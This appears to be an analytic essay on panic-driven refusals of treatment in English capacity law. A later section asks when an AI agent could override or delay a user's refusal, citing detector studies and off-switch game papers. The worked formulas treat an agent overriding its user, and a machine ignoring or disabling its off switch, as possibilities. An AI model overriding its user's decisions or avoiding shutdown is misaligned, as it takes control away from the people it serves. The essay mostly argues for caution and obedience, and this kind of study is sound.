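Doubts about capacity can also disappear as soon as the patient agrees. *In whose best interests?* (Fovargue, 2021) discusses the Rochdale case, in which the patient, C, changed her mind while a lawyer was on the way to court. The judge declared that she lacked capacity, and her doctors then operated on the basis of her consent. Fovargue objects that nobody explained how C could lack capacity when she disagreed and have it when she agreed. She makes the same objection about MB, but it is weaker in that case because MB had about twelve hours for her panic to pass.

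Philosophers have offered two defences of scrutinising refusals more closely. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that the obvious way to treat everyone alike would be to test every patient, which he calls "paternalistic in the extreme". Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, argues from the consequences of mistakes that the test should be harder to pass for refusals. If a patient lacks capacity, a doctor who wrongly accepts her "yes" gives her a treatment that is probably good for her, while a doctor who wrongly accepts her "no" may deprive her of one she needs.

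Douglas considers only cases in which a doctor wrongly accepts a patient's decision. Wrongly rejecting a decision is also worse when the patient has refused, because staff may hold down and treat someone who was able to decide. Wrongly rejecting a consent usually means a delay while somebody else decides. The argument is a good reason to examine a dangerous refusal carefully, but we can't tell from it how strict the test should be.

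Maclean suggests assessing patients before they decide, or having someone who doesn't know their decision assess them. This would stop an assessor from inferring incapacity from an unwelcome decision. But it would work badly for panic, since MB was calm and willing when the psychiatrist saw her.

Doctors would do better to look for warning signs that don't depend on the patient disagreeing with them, such as hyperventilation or a sudden reversal of a long-held wish. They could also check for these signs when a frightened patient says yes, as Giovanna Ciarlariello did when she agreed to continue her angiogram.

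### Able to say yes but not no

A risk-sensitive threshold builds the imbalance between consent and refusal into the definition of capacity. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications from 1984 to 2021 that debated such a threshold. Of these, 22 supported raising the threshold as the risk rises. Another 12 supported a fixed threshold, but with stronger evidence required that a patient meets it when the risk is high. The other seven endorsed neither.

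The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave one of the early defences. They see a finding of capacity as a decision about who gets to choose, so it has to balance a patient's freedom against her welfare, and her welfare matters more as the danger grows. They add that people already judge each other's competence this way in ordinary life. They also think doctors mostly recommend what is good for their patients, so it is reasonable to presume a refusal goes against the patient's interests until someone shows otherwise.

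On this view, a patient can have enough capacity to accept a treatment but not enough to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept this, and Brock later argued that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning, so someone might be able to do one but not the other. Many critics think this makes no sense. If a frightened woman's "yes" would count but her "no" would not, there is little point in asking her, and Maclean says she has no choice at all.

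Charles Culver and Bernard Gert think Buchanan and Brock have merged two questions. In their view, an assessor should first ask whether the patient can make this type of decision, and only then whether to respect the decision she has made. They are unconvinced by the argument that risk-sensitivity fits existing practice, because they consider the legal tradition "vague and confused".

Mark Wicclair worries about how assessors would use a movable threshold for capacity. A doctor who dreads the outcome could set it so high that no patient would pass. For patients who agree, the doctor could set it so low that even badly confused people would count as capable and get no protection. The promise never to overrule a capable patient would also mean little if a doctor could find her incapable whenever the danger was great. Brock replied that the doctor must still find something wrong with how the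 patient is deciding, so the risk is never enough by itself. This is a fair answer for most patients, but it protects a terrified one less, because fear nearly always affects thinking in some way an assessor can point to.

Den Hartogh's partial solution seems right. The right to make a decision covers whichever option a person picks. A patient who lacks the capacity to refuse treatment therefore also lacks the capacity to accept it, and if she changes her mind and agrees, the doctors still need consent from someone who can give it for her. But the standard for capacity may rise with the danger of the choice as a whole, as long as it is the same for accepting and refusing. On this view, C's last-minute agreement could not have replaced the consent that the judge had just said she was unable to give, unless she had since regained capacity.

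Several of the psychiatrists whom Kane and colleagues interviewed set a higher standard for capacity as the risk rises. One described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing whom another assessor had found to lack capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, the psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The two assessors may have disagreed about her, but if the second finding depended on the new estimate of the risk, she gained capacity without any change in her mind.

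Much of the disagreement is about what the word "capacity" should be used to decide. Berens and Kim found that all 12 publications that decide a patient's abilities and her right to choose in a single step supported a risk-sensitive threshold, while none of the seven that use two steps did. English law leans towards the single step, since a patient with capacity may refuse treatment however terrible the result. This protects patients strongly, but a judge who is worried about the result can act on that worry only through the finding about capacity. Culver and Gert's separation of the two steps would make the worry explicit, but it would also let doctors openly consider overruling someone who is able to decide, which English law forbids.

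### What counts as weighing?

Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, asks us to imagine telling a man at traffic lights that a lorry is speeding towards him and ignoring red lights. He understands, and steps into its path. We would say that he failed to use the information because we assume he wants to stay alive and judge that he ought to have responded differently, not because we observed anything going wrong in his head.

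Banner argues that clinicians do the same when they decide whether a patient can "use or weigh" what they have told her. They are judging whether the information affected her decision in the right way. If a clinician tacitly assumes that the right way ends in agreement, they are in effect applying the outcome test that English law rejects. The lawyer Marc Stauch, whom Maclean quotes, suspected that this happens. He argued that when a patient cares a great deal about something others think trivial, they easily conclude that she cannot weigh the information. His point applies to fear of needles, since others think a needle prick trivial.

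Even reasoning well may not help a patient. In a 1995 case that Banner describes, a depressed woman with a personality disorder had refused to eat until her life was in danger. She explained her reasons clearly and rigorously, but the judge took her "acute self-analysis" as grounds for doubting that she had made a true choice. If both confusion and clarity count against a patient, it is hard to see what she could have said to convince him.

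Banner would keep the test. Doctors often make value judgments, for instance when they call a blood pressure too high, and this is uncontroversial when people agree on the standard. Banner thinks assessors should ask only whether a decision could reasonably follow from what the patient knows, believes and values, without deciding which answer is correct. The test sometimes protects people who seem very odd. In *Re C*, a man with schizophrenia who believed he was a world-famous doctor refused an amputation for gangrene, and the court held that he had the capacity to refuse it.

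Banner suggests that assessors consider whether their doubts concern a patient's beliefs, values or emotions. Writing this down would help, because a vague sense that something is wrong is hard to challenge. But for emotions, Banner asks whether the patient's response is appropriate or proportionate. This is a poor test for phobias, which are always out of proportion to the danger but usually leave people able to decide.

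### When fear blocks what a person cares about

People also need emotions to decide. The philosopher Wijsbek, whom den Hartogh quotes, wrote that "to decide is to jump, and in order to jump one needs emotions." Banner, drawing on the philosopher Louis Charland, says that decisions about treatment have an important emotional element. One of Banner's examples is a woman with chronic depression who needs surgery for an ovarian tumour. She can discuss the options and knows she will probably die without the operation, but she feels too little for the outcome to matter to her.

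Fear may draw attention to pain or helplessness that a doctor has overlooked. A patient's terror therefore doesn't prove that she is unable to decide, and the Court of Appeal in *Re MB* agreed. Den Hartogh suggests that people need to be able to correct themselves, so that "a red light should come on" if someone's first emotional reaction leads away from her own priorities. An ordinary nervous patient flinches and then holds out her arm again, but a patient in severe panic may never correct herself.

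Harcarik, Kim and Millum work out this idea in more detail in *The ability to value* (2024). They argue that the four abilities American clinicians look for are incomplete, and propose a fifth, the ability to value. To have it, a person must have values and be able to access them when making the decision, reason with them, and act on the result.

Strong fear can block a person's access to the other things they care about. For example, someone may have said they want a treatment that can be given only by injection. When the time comes, fear of the needle overrides everything else they care about. They know why they should want the injection, but they don't feel like having it.

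Other people know exactly what they want but can't act on it. Harcarik and colleagues quote a patient with anorexia who longed to eat some melon her mother had brought to the hospital. But her hands shook and she couldn't eat it, "no matter how hard I tried". MB may have had either problem, or both. The difference could affect what help to offer. A patient who has lost sight of what she wants may need a reminder, while one who still knows may need a sedative or a hand to hold.

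This proposal protects people with unusual values better than a test of whether those values are sensible would. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a person who wants surgeons to remove a healthy limb because it feels alien. The person chooses after comparing a future without the limb to one of constant distress. Clinicians may be appalled, but the person's ability to value seems intact. JH, who had refused hospital tests for years because they would feel like a violation, could make a similar case.

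To prevent misuse, Harcarik and colleagues would find incapacity only if the impairment is substantial and comes from some dysfunction of the mind or brain, though the person needs no diagnosis. Even then, they say, doctors should not necessarily use force. But they leave assessors to judge what is substantial, and many people at the dentist know why they should want an injection but don't feel like having it. So some of the vagueness that Banner found in "use or weigh" remains.

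Appelbaum, the psychiatrist behind the four abilities, would want evidence before adding another that the new criterion identifies people who really are impaired, doesn't flag people who aren't, and gives similar results with different assessors. Harcarik and colleagues admit they have no such data. They have given the best description so far of how panic might take away someone's ability to decide, but nobody has shown that clinicians can reliably detect this loss.

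### Which wish is hers?

When judges override a frightened woman, they often say that they are giving her what she really wants. Mr Justice Holman said that the expectant mother with agoraphobia would choose to give birth in hospital if she did not have the condition. Fletcher (2021), in *On care, coercion and childbirth in the Court of Protection*, objects that this replaces the actual woman with an imaginary one. The actual woman lived with agoraphobia and knew what leaving home was like for her. Fletcher thinks Holman should have treated her wish to stay at home as a view based on experience rather than as a symptom.

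Holman had some support from the woman. According to his judgment, she said she preferred a home birth because of her agoraphobia. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project reports that some of the lawyers later suggested she had wanted a hospital birth. But someone can explain where a wish comes from and still hold it. A man who won't fly because he was once in a plane crash knows the cause of his fear, and he may still prefer the train. It would have been better to ask her whether she wished she could go to hospital, and what help she would accept to get there. The judgment doesn't record her answer to either question, or her views on being restrained.

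Wilkinson was more cautious than Fletcher. He found Holman's claim hard to evaluate without knowing more about the woman, and noted that someone with agoraphobia might also have a strong, separate wish for a natural birth at home. Even if she did, that wish could conflict with her strong desire for a healthy baby, and knowing that both wishes were her own would not settle which should take priority.

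Wilkinson therefore looked for a plan that might satisfy both. She could start labour at home, and staff would take her to hospital only if something went wrong, using sedation or restraint if necessary. Trained staff could be on call, and the midwives could warn the ambulance service when labour began. The hearing had already taken place, so nobody would lose time going to court in an emergency.

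On Holman's figures, only about 10% of such births need an urgent transfer. If the woman was as likely to resist a planned admission as an emergency one, staff would have to use force about a tenth as often under Wilkinson's plan. But when they did, she would be in labour and need to be moved urgently. Wilkinson accepted that his plan carried some extra medical risk. He called it potentially a reasonable compromise and left open whether the order was justified.

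One reader replied that this third option wasn't real, because even if Holman had approved a home birth, staff would have taken the woman to hospital once a complication arose. But doctors had gone to court because they expected her to refuse, and without an order it was unclear what they could do if she did. The barrister Alex Ruck Keene, writing on Mental Capacity Law and Policy, also couldn't see from the judgment why a medical team could not have stood by at her home. He thought Holman should have explained whether this was too dangerous or the health service lacked the staff. The Mental Capacity Act requires decision-makers to consider less restrictive options, so this is a serious omission even if Holman chose correctly.

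### The baby nobody may count

English judges are not allowed to weigh a fetus's interests against a woman's, but critics believe that they do so without saying it. *Are we still "policing pregnancy"?*, by Fovargue and Miola, examines seven cases from the 1990s, and in all of them a court declared a caesarean lawful against the woman's wishes. Fovargue also studied seven cases, reported since 2012, about pregnant women under mental health legislation. All seven judgments mentioned the fetus, but only three mentioned the presumption of capacity and only two mentioned the views of people close to the woman.

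Judges have come close to admitting it. Lord Justice Thorpe wrote outside court in the 1990s that it was hard for a trial judge "to suppress his every instinct to avert tragedy". In a 2020 case about a woman called R, Mr Justice Hayden said that courts would almost always decline to authorise treatment that a patient had refused while she had capacity, but added that it would rarely be in a pregnant woman's best interests to let a healthy, viable fetus die or suffer brain damage. Fletcher contrasts this with recent anorexia cases, in which courts have increasingly respected patients' wishes even at the risk of death.

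Ruck Keene partly defends the judges. A woman who wants a healthy baby has her own interest in the baby's safety, so a court that considers it is not necessarily cheating. But he thinks this reasoning sometimes comes "uncomfortably close to a misleading legal fiction", though not necessarily in Holman's case. If the law let judges consider the fetus's interests directly, they could at least weigh them openly against the woman's.

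Changing the law in that way could make matters much worse for women. If judges could weigh the fetus's interests directly, they could overrule a woman whose capacity nobody doubted, as some American courts did in the 1980s. Maclean cites a 1987 survey of 21 American cases in which doctors sought orders for compulsory caesareans. Courts granted 86% of the orders. Of the women in those cases, 81% were not white and 24% did not speak English as their first language. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to expect judges to weigh the woman's interests against the fetus's fairly.

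A more modest remedy is for judges to ask whether they would reach the same finding about someone with the same fear who wasn't pregnant. They might well have done so in MB's case, because the psychiatrist's evidence was about what panic did to her thinking and would have applied equally to a woman who wanted her appendix out but couldn't face the needle. That evidence would not have applied to C, whom the judge found incapable largely because she seemed to accept her own death.

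### Should the test go altogether?

In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that states must not take away people's right to make their own decisions because of how well they reason. It objected that functional tests of capacity fall mainly on disabled people and depend on an assessor being able to judge the inner workings of the mind. It wanted states to support people in deciding for themselves. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences" rather than on the person's best interests.

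Some of Fovargue's evidence supports the charge of discrimination. In 2012 Mr Justice Mostyn said he was struggling to imagine how a patient detained with a diagnosed mental illness could have capacity, and the Official Solicitor had to explain that it was possible. The English test also applies only to people with some impairment or disturbance of the mind, so a calm person without one can make a terrible decision and nobody will examine how they reached it.

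The committee's alternative is attractive when there is time. Support might mean treating a phobia, changing the equipment or bringing in someone the patient trusts, and English law already requires all practicable steps of this kind before anyone finds that a patient lacks capacity. But support can fail, and then "will and preferences" may conflict. Ruck Keene observes that, from the convention's perspective, one could say the expectant mother's overriding will was to have her baby safely. Somebody still has to decide whether that outranks her wish to stay at home, and if they decide it does, they may send her to hospital against her protests, as Holman was prepared to do.

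English law has moved partway toward giving more weight to a person's wishes. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), Mr Justice Jackson went to the hospital to meet a man who was refusing a life-saving amputation of his foot, and said that giving proper weight to the man's wishes and feelings was of great importance. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended changing the Mental Capacity Act to require decision-makers to give "particular weight" to such wishes and feelings. Parliament left this out of its 2019 amending Act.

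Only one of the seven criticisms, the UN committee's, is an argument for abolishing the capacity test. Culver, Gert and Wicclair want to abolish one part of it, the threshold that moves with risk, and their case is strongest when a patient would be judged able to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. The complaints about refusals, vague weighing, the silent fetus and the "real" wish are arguments for reform. Doctors and judges could meet much of them by also questioning frightened patients who consent, recording exactly what they think has gone wrong, and explaining why a milder plan would not be enough. The criticism about emotion mainly limits what can be inferred from fear, but if Harcarik and colleagues are right, the test also needs to cover a fifth ability, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

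## How sure must an AI agent be that a user is panicking, and can it be that sure?

An AI agent may have only a few typed words to go on, whereas a psychiatrist who doubts a frightened patient's capacity can watch her, question her and come back the next day. Researchers have tested how well AI systems judge legal capacity from case files and how well they spot people in crisis. None of the studies below tested whether a system can tell a panic-driven refusal from a considered one, so they give only a rough idea of how well an agent would do.

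### Judging capacity from a case file

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for assessment. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, a more limited measure or no measure. The researchers rewrote each file in a standard form, left out the board's recommendation, and asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for their own.

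The models recommended full guardianship for 88 to 94% of the people for whom the board had recommended it, and wrongly recommended it for 10 to 18% of the others. They were right for only about 30% of the people whom the board had placed in a category for old age, disability or serious illness, where guardianship depends on the person's own request. For this group, they usually recommended full guardianship instead. The files did not show whether the person had made a request, which partly explains the errors. But most of the errors would have taken away more of the person's rights than the board recommended.

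This study applies only loosely to panic, because nearly half of the people in it had dementia and few had an anxiety disorder. The models also used specialists' descriptions of each person's orientation, insight and judgment, which an agent would not have for a user who messages it.

### Spotting a crisis in messages

Health companies have built detectors for suicidal and other dangerous messages. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested one made by Verily, which employs most of them. Language models wrote 1,800 messages for the test, half of them crises. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. On 794 messages from another company's dataset, it caught 98.2% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other messages.

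The simulated messages were probably easier to classify than real ones. In 91% of the crisis messages the writer stated the danger outright, while the harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance. A terrified patient who types "cancel the operation" is also writing about an appointment, so the message could look harmless.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. In a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that screened the same conversations flagged all six and five others, so 5 of its 11 flags were wrong even though it misclassified fewer than 1% of the conversations. With only six real cases to test it on, the share it would catch in the long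 run could be as low as 54%. Ash's separate classifier for such messages missed some from a user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm.

In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), trained staff read 171,468 pieces of text that teenagers had typed on their phones and labelled 749 (0.44%) as suicide-related. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, found 86% of these, but only 36% of its flags were correct. The researchers' own list of words and phrases found as many, and 57% of its flags were correct.

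Even correctly flagged entries often did not show that the writer was actively suicidal. In one group of teenagers, about 20% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A panic detector would probably have a similar problem, since people write "I'm freaking out" about deadlines.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gives no figure for panic. OpenAI compares finding such conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more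 healthy people than sick ones.

Developers also lack a firm standard to train against. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether a model had responded well to someone in serious difficulty, any two of them agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. Detection rates vary widely between studies. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a pooled review of studies that screened for conditions such as depression and anxiety, found that GPT-4 caught 83% of cases on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 97%.

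### What the words leave out

Stronger models released since these studies may make fewer mistakes, but they would still have only the same words to work from. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limitation. Ten language models read transcripts of three psychiatric interviews with a simulated patient, while 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the videos. Both groups rated the same 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess.

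GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, agreed with an expert panel on 72% of the ratings, slightly more than the clinicians' average of 68%. But a clinician has to see the patient to rate nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness, perplexity and rapidly changing emotions. GPT-5.1 rated these symptoms "not assessable" 63% of the time, while "not assessable" was never the clinicians' most common answer.

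GPT-5.1's caution would be useful in an agent. The clinicians tended to make the opposite mistake, deciding that a symptom was present or absent when the experts thought nobody could tell. But much of the evidence of panic in the medical cases was visible. The heart patient hyperventilated, and MB pushed the mask away. An agent would have seen none of this if either of them had sent it a one-line message.

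Voice gives more information, but so far not enough. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, a review, describes a system that separated people at high and low risk of suicide with 81% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). The researchers trained it separately on men and women because the vocal signs of risk differed between them. *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 78% accuracy in the first phase of a study of 90 psychiatric patients.

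An agent that knows a lot about its user's past could also notice that an instruction reverses a plan the user has kept to for weeks, which is one of the better warning signs. The time of day is a weaker one. Bloom and colleagues found suicide-related text most often between midnight and 6 am, but plenty of calm people deal with their email then.

Inferring hidden motives from this history is riskier. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers why people do things from several days of records of their computer use. On a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored much higher for depth than an earlier system's (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers did not test it on people in distress. An agent with a deep but mistaken explanation of its user's behavior could override her more confidently than an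 agent with no explanation.

### European limits on reading emotions

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of the more informative methods of detecting panic. Its definition of an emotion recognition system, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, covers systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under European Commission guidelines, that data includes facial expressions, voice patterns and keystrokes, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

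The Act bans inferring emotions in this way at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer whose agent listened for panic in a worker's voice would therefore need a medical or safety reason. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the Act classes emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as high-risk.

The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, according to the Act's *Recital 18*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But a developer could not easily avoid the rules by renaming what its system detects. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the Commission's guidelines rule out calling an angry emotion an "angry attitude", and they would presumably rule out "panicked attitude" too.

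An agent that reads only the content of a message seems to fall outside the definition, because words are not biometric data. Developers therefore have the most freedom to use text, although it is the least informative signal of whether a user is panicking.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose users refuse AI agents 100,000 times, and panic drives 1,000 (1%) of those refusals. A detector catches 90% of the panic-driven refusals and wrongly flags 5% of the considered ones.

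| | Panic-driven | Considered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The detector seldom flags a considered refusal, but considered refusals are 99 times as common as panicked ones, so most of the flags are false.

Whether 15% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a refusal is panic-driven, H the harm of obeying a panic-driven refusal, and W the wrong of overriding a considered one. Obeying costs pH on average, because it does harm only if the user is panicking. Overriding costs (1 − p)W, because it does wrong only if she isn't. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice when

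(1 − p)W < pH, which is the same as p > W/(W + H).

If H is 100 and W is 300, the agent should override only when p is above 300/400, or 75%. At 15%, the expected harm is about 15 from obeying and about 254 from overriding.

The formula understates the harm of overriding someone who really is panicking by setting it at zero. Many psychiatric patients felt violated by treatment they needed. If that harm is set at 40, the required certainty rises to 300/(300 + 100 − 40), or 83%.

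How sure the agent must be also depends on the kind of override. Declining to send a message that the user can easily send himself might be a wrong of only 10, which would lower the required confidence to 10/110, or about 9%, but the refusal prevents nothing if he then sends the message himself.

### Can a detector reach 75%?

A detector that catches 900 panic-driven refusals could wrongly flag at most 300 of the 99,000 considered refusals if three quarters of its flags are to be right. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, compared with 5% in the example.

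The next table applies the same arithmetic to real detectors, assuming 1% of messages are real cases. It includes a general moderation model from OpenAI that Nelson and colleagues tested alongside Verily's filter. The false-alarm rate for GPT-4o mini is calculated from the other figures Bloom and colleagues reported. The tests measured how well these systems detect suicidal or other crisis messages, which are probably easier to recognise than panic.

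| Detector and test material | Real cases caught | False alarms | Flags right if 1% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 56% |
| Verily's filter, another company's dataset | 98.2% | 14.1% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, another company's dataset | 88.2% | 10.1% | 8% |
| Ash's screening model, real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 55% |
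| GPT-4o mini, teenagers' typing | 86% | 0.7% | 56% |

Only OpenAI's moderation model exceeds 75%, and only on the simulated messages, where it missed more than half of the crises. A developer can make flags more reliable by flagging only the most obvious cases. But on the other dataset, the same model's flags would have been right just 8% of the time, so good results on one set of messages are weak evidence of how well a model will do on another.

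On this evidence, an agent reading text cannot be 75% sure that a particular user is panicking. Nelson and colleagues reach a similar view about crises generally. They think their filter should not run fully autonomously because it raises false alarms, and they want a person to check what it flags.

### What a hold changes

Suppose the agent can hold the instruction for a few hours, at a loss of 5, and can then tell for certain from the user's answer whether she was panicking. For a flagged refusal, the expected loss is 5 from holding, 15 from obeying and 254 from overriding. Holding has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 5% and about 98%. Below 5%, the agent should obey. This includes refusals the detector didn't flag, because only about one in a thousand of them is panic-driven.

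So an agent that can delay carrying out an instruction doesn't need to be close to 75% sure that the user is panicking. It would still delay 4,950 people who meant what they said in order to catch 900 who didn't, and the 4,950 may mind the delay more than the figure of 5 suggests.

It is also optimistic to assume that a hold settles the matter, since a phobia of many years will not be gone by morning. If the agent obeys whenever the hold has settled nothing, holding still has a lower expected loss than obeying at once, as long as the hold settles the matter in at least about a third of cases (5/15.4). For a user who says "stop trading" in a falling market, the loss from a hold of a few hours could be far greater than 5.

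### Why high stakes do not settle it in law

Suppose the harm of obeying a panic-driven refusal is 2,700 instead of 100, perhaps because the user could die. The threshold for overriding falls to 300/3,000, or 10%. A flag that is right 15% of the time now exceeds that threshold, since the expected harm is about 415 from obeying and still about 254 from overriding. If there is no time for a hold, the formula implies that the agent should override all 5,850 flagged users, including 4,950 who can decide for themselves.

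English law prevents this result because a court must decide two questions in a fixed order. It first decides whether the person is more likely than not to lack capacity, which means a chance above 50%. The size of the harm does not lower that threshold. If the person does lack capacity, the court then considers their best interests, and the harm can count as a reason to override only at this stage. A 15% chance that the person lacks capacity therefore fails the first test, whether H is 100 or 2,700.

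The formula gives a bar of 50% only when H and W are equal. The law's first stage requires more certainty than the formula when H is larger, and less when W is larger, as in the original example. A judge who was 60% sure that a person lacked capacity would find incapacity, then consider best interests without discounting for the 40% chance of being wrong. That second stage still gives some protection, as when Mr Justice Hayden declined to order dialysis for JM.

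With H at 2,700, obeying all the flagged refusals would cause 900 × 2,700, or 2.43 million, units of harm, while overriding them all would cause 4,950 × 300, or about 1.49 million. If those figures are right, the law allows more harm than it prevents. A defender of the law would reply that a right to refuse is worth little if it can be overridden whenever the predicted harm is large enough.

The stronger reason for an agent to follow the law here is that H, the harm, is only an estimate, made by whoever wants to override the user. By raising its estimate from 100 to 2,700, an agent would lower the required certainty from 75% to 10% without learning anything new about the user. An agent might also interpret any refusal that gets in the way of its task as panic. A separate first stage would at least require evidence about the user's state of mind before the agent could count the harm.

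Judges and philosophers who favour a risk-sensitive threshold do take the stakes into account, by requiring more capacity for a graver decision. Even then, somebody must show that the person does not meet the higher standard. The advice to American ambulance crews described earlier is closer to the formula, because it tells crews that are still unsure to do what seems best for the patient.

A flag that was right 60% of the time might not satisfy an English court either, because that figure describes a group of people who sent similar messages. The legal test is about how one person is making one decision, and an agent would normally have to ask the user a question to find that out.

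### The off-switch game

A related problem is when a machine that is trying to help someone should let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to its user. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the user decides whether to switch it off.

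Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the user. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which value is correct and chooses rationally, she will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −6. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 5 on average. The machine does better by deferring to her because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have been bad. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

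If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5(1 − e) − 3e, or 5 − 8e, which is better than acting only when e is below 37.5%. If the machine is 90% sure that the action is worth 10, acting becomes better once e passes about 6%, so a confident machine has reason to ignore a user who makes even occasional mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

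Δ = σ²R − |μ|C

Here Δ is the machine's gain from waiting, μ is its best guess of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that guess. R measures how strongly the user's choices follow the true value, and C is the chance that the user overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty raises the gain from waiting, and a more erratic user lowers it. If R is zero or negative, waiting is never worth more than the machine's next best option.

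Their example of a user who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car should clearly drive safely to school, and the toddler cannot judge whether anything is wrong. It is harder to decide whether a panicking adult should have the switch, because she usually has information about her own life that the machine lacks.

The kind of error matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who errs mostly in "unimportant" situations, when the options are close in value. Panic can cause errors when the stakes are high. MB agreed to the operation several times, then refused on the operating table, when a great deal depended on her answer. If fear makes people more likely to refuse something the more they need it, R could turn negative, and the machine would have no reason to defer. Uncertainty alone may therefore not keep an agent obedient to a frightened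 user.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what its user wants is of little use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the user in their model is the machine's only source of information. A machine with another source, such as an agent that can read years of its user's email, might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide.

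### When obedience is the safer mistake

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders and learns from them what its user wants. They proved that complete obedience is the best policy only if the user is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a machine with a correct model of the user can do better by sometimes disobeying, and its long-run gain is larger when the user makes more mistakes.

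The result depends heavily on the machine having a correct model of what the user cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those things from the model in simulations, the machine disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations made it more obedient and did much less damage.

This could go wrong with the heart patient. An agent whose model included only survival, pain and money would not account for his dread of being unconscious, so it would attribute his refusal to error.

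Milli and colleagues suggest that the machine obey a number of early orders and record how often its own model would have led it to disagree. If that happens often, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. An agent could do the same with everyday instructions. If it regularly thinks its user is wrong about restaurants and train times, it should not trust its judgment about her refusal of surgery. For the time being, Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience.

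### Later versions of the game

The original off-switch game assumes that the user knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that, under the best joint strategy, the machine sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. Each of the four combinations is equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If the AI always asks, she does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the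 AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

Giving the user more information, or letting her and the machine communicate a little, can even make the machine defer less. But if the machine can tell the user everything it has observed, it can safely leave the whole decision to her.

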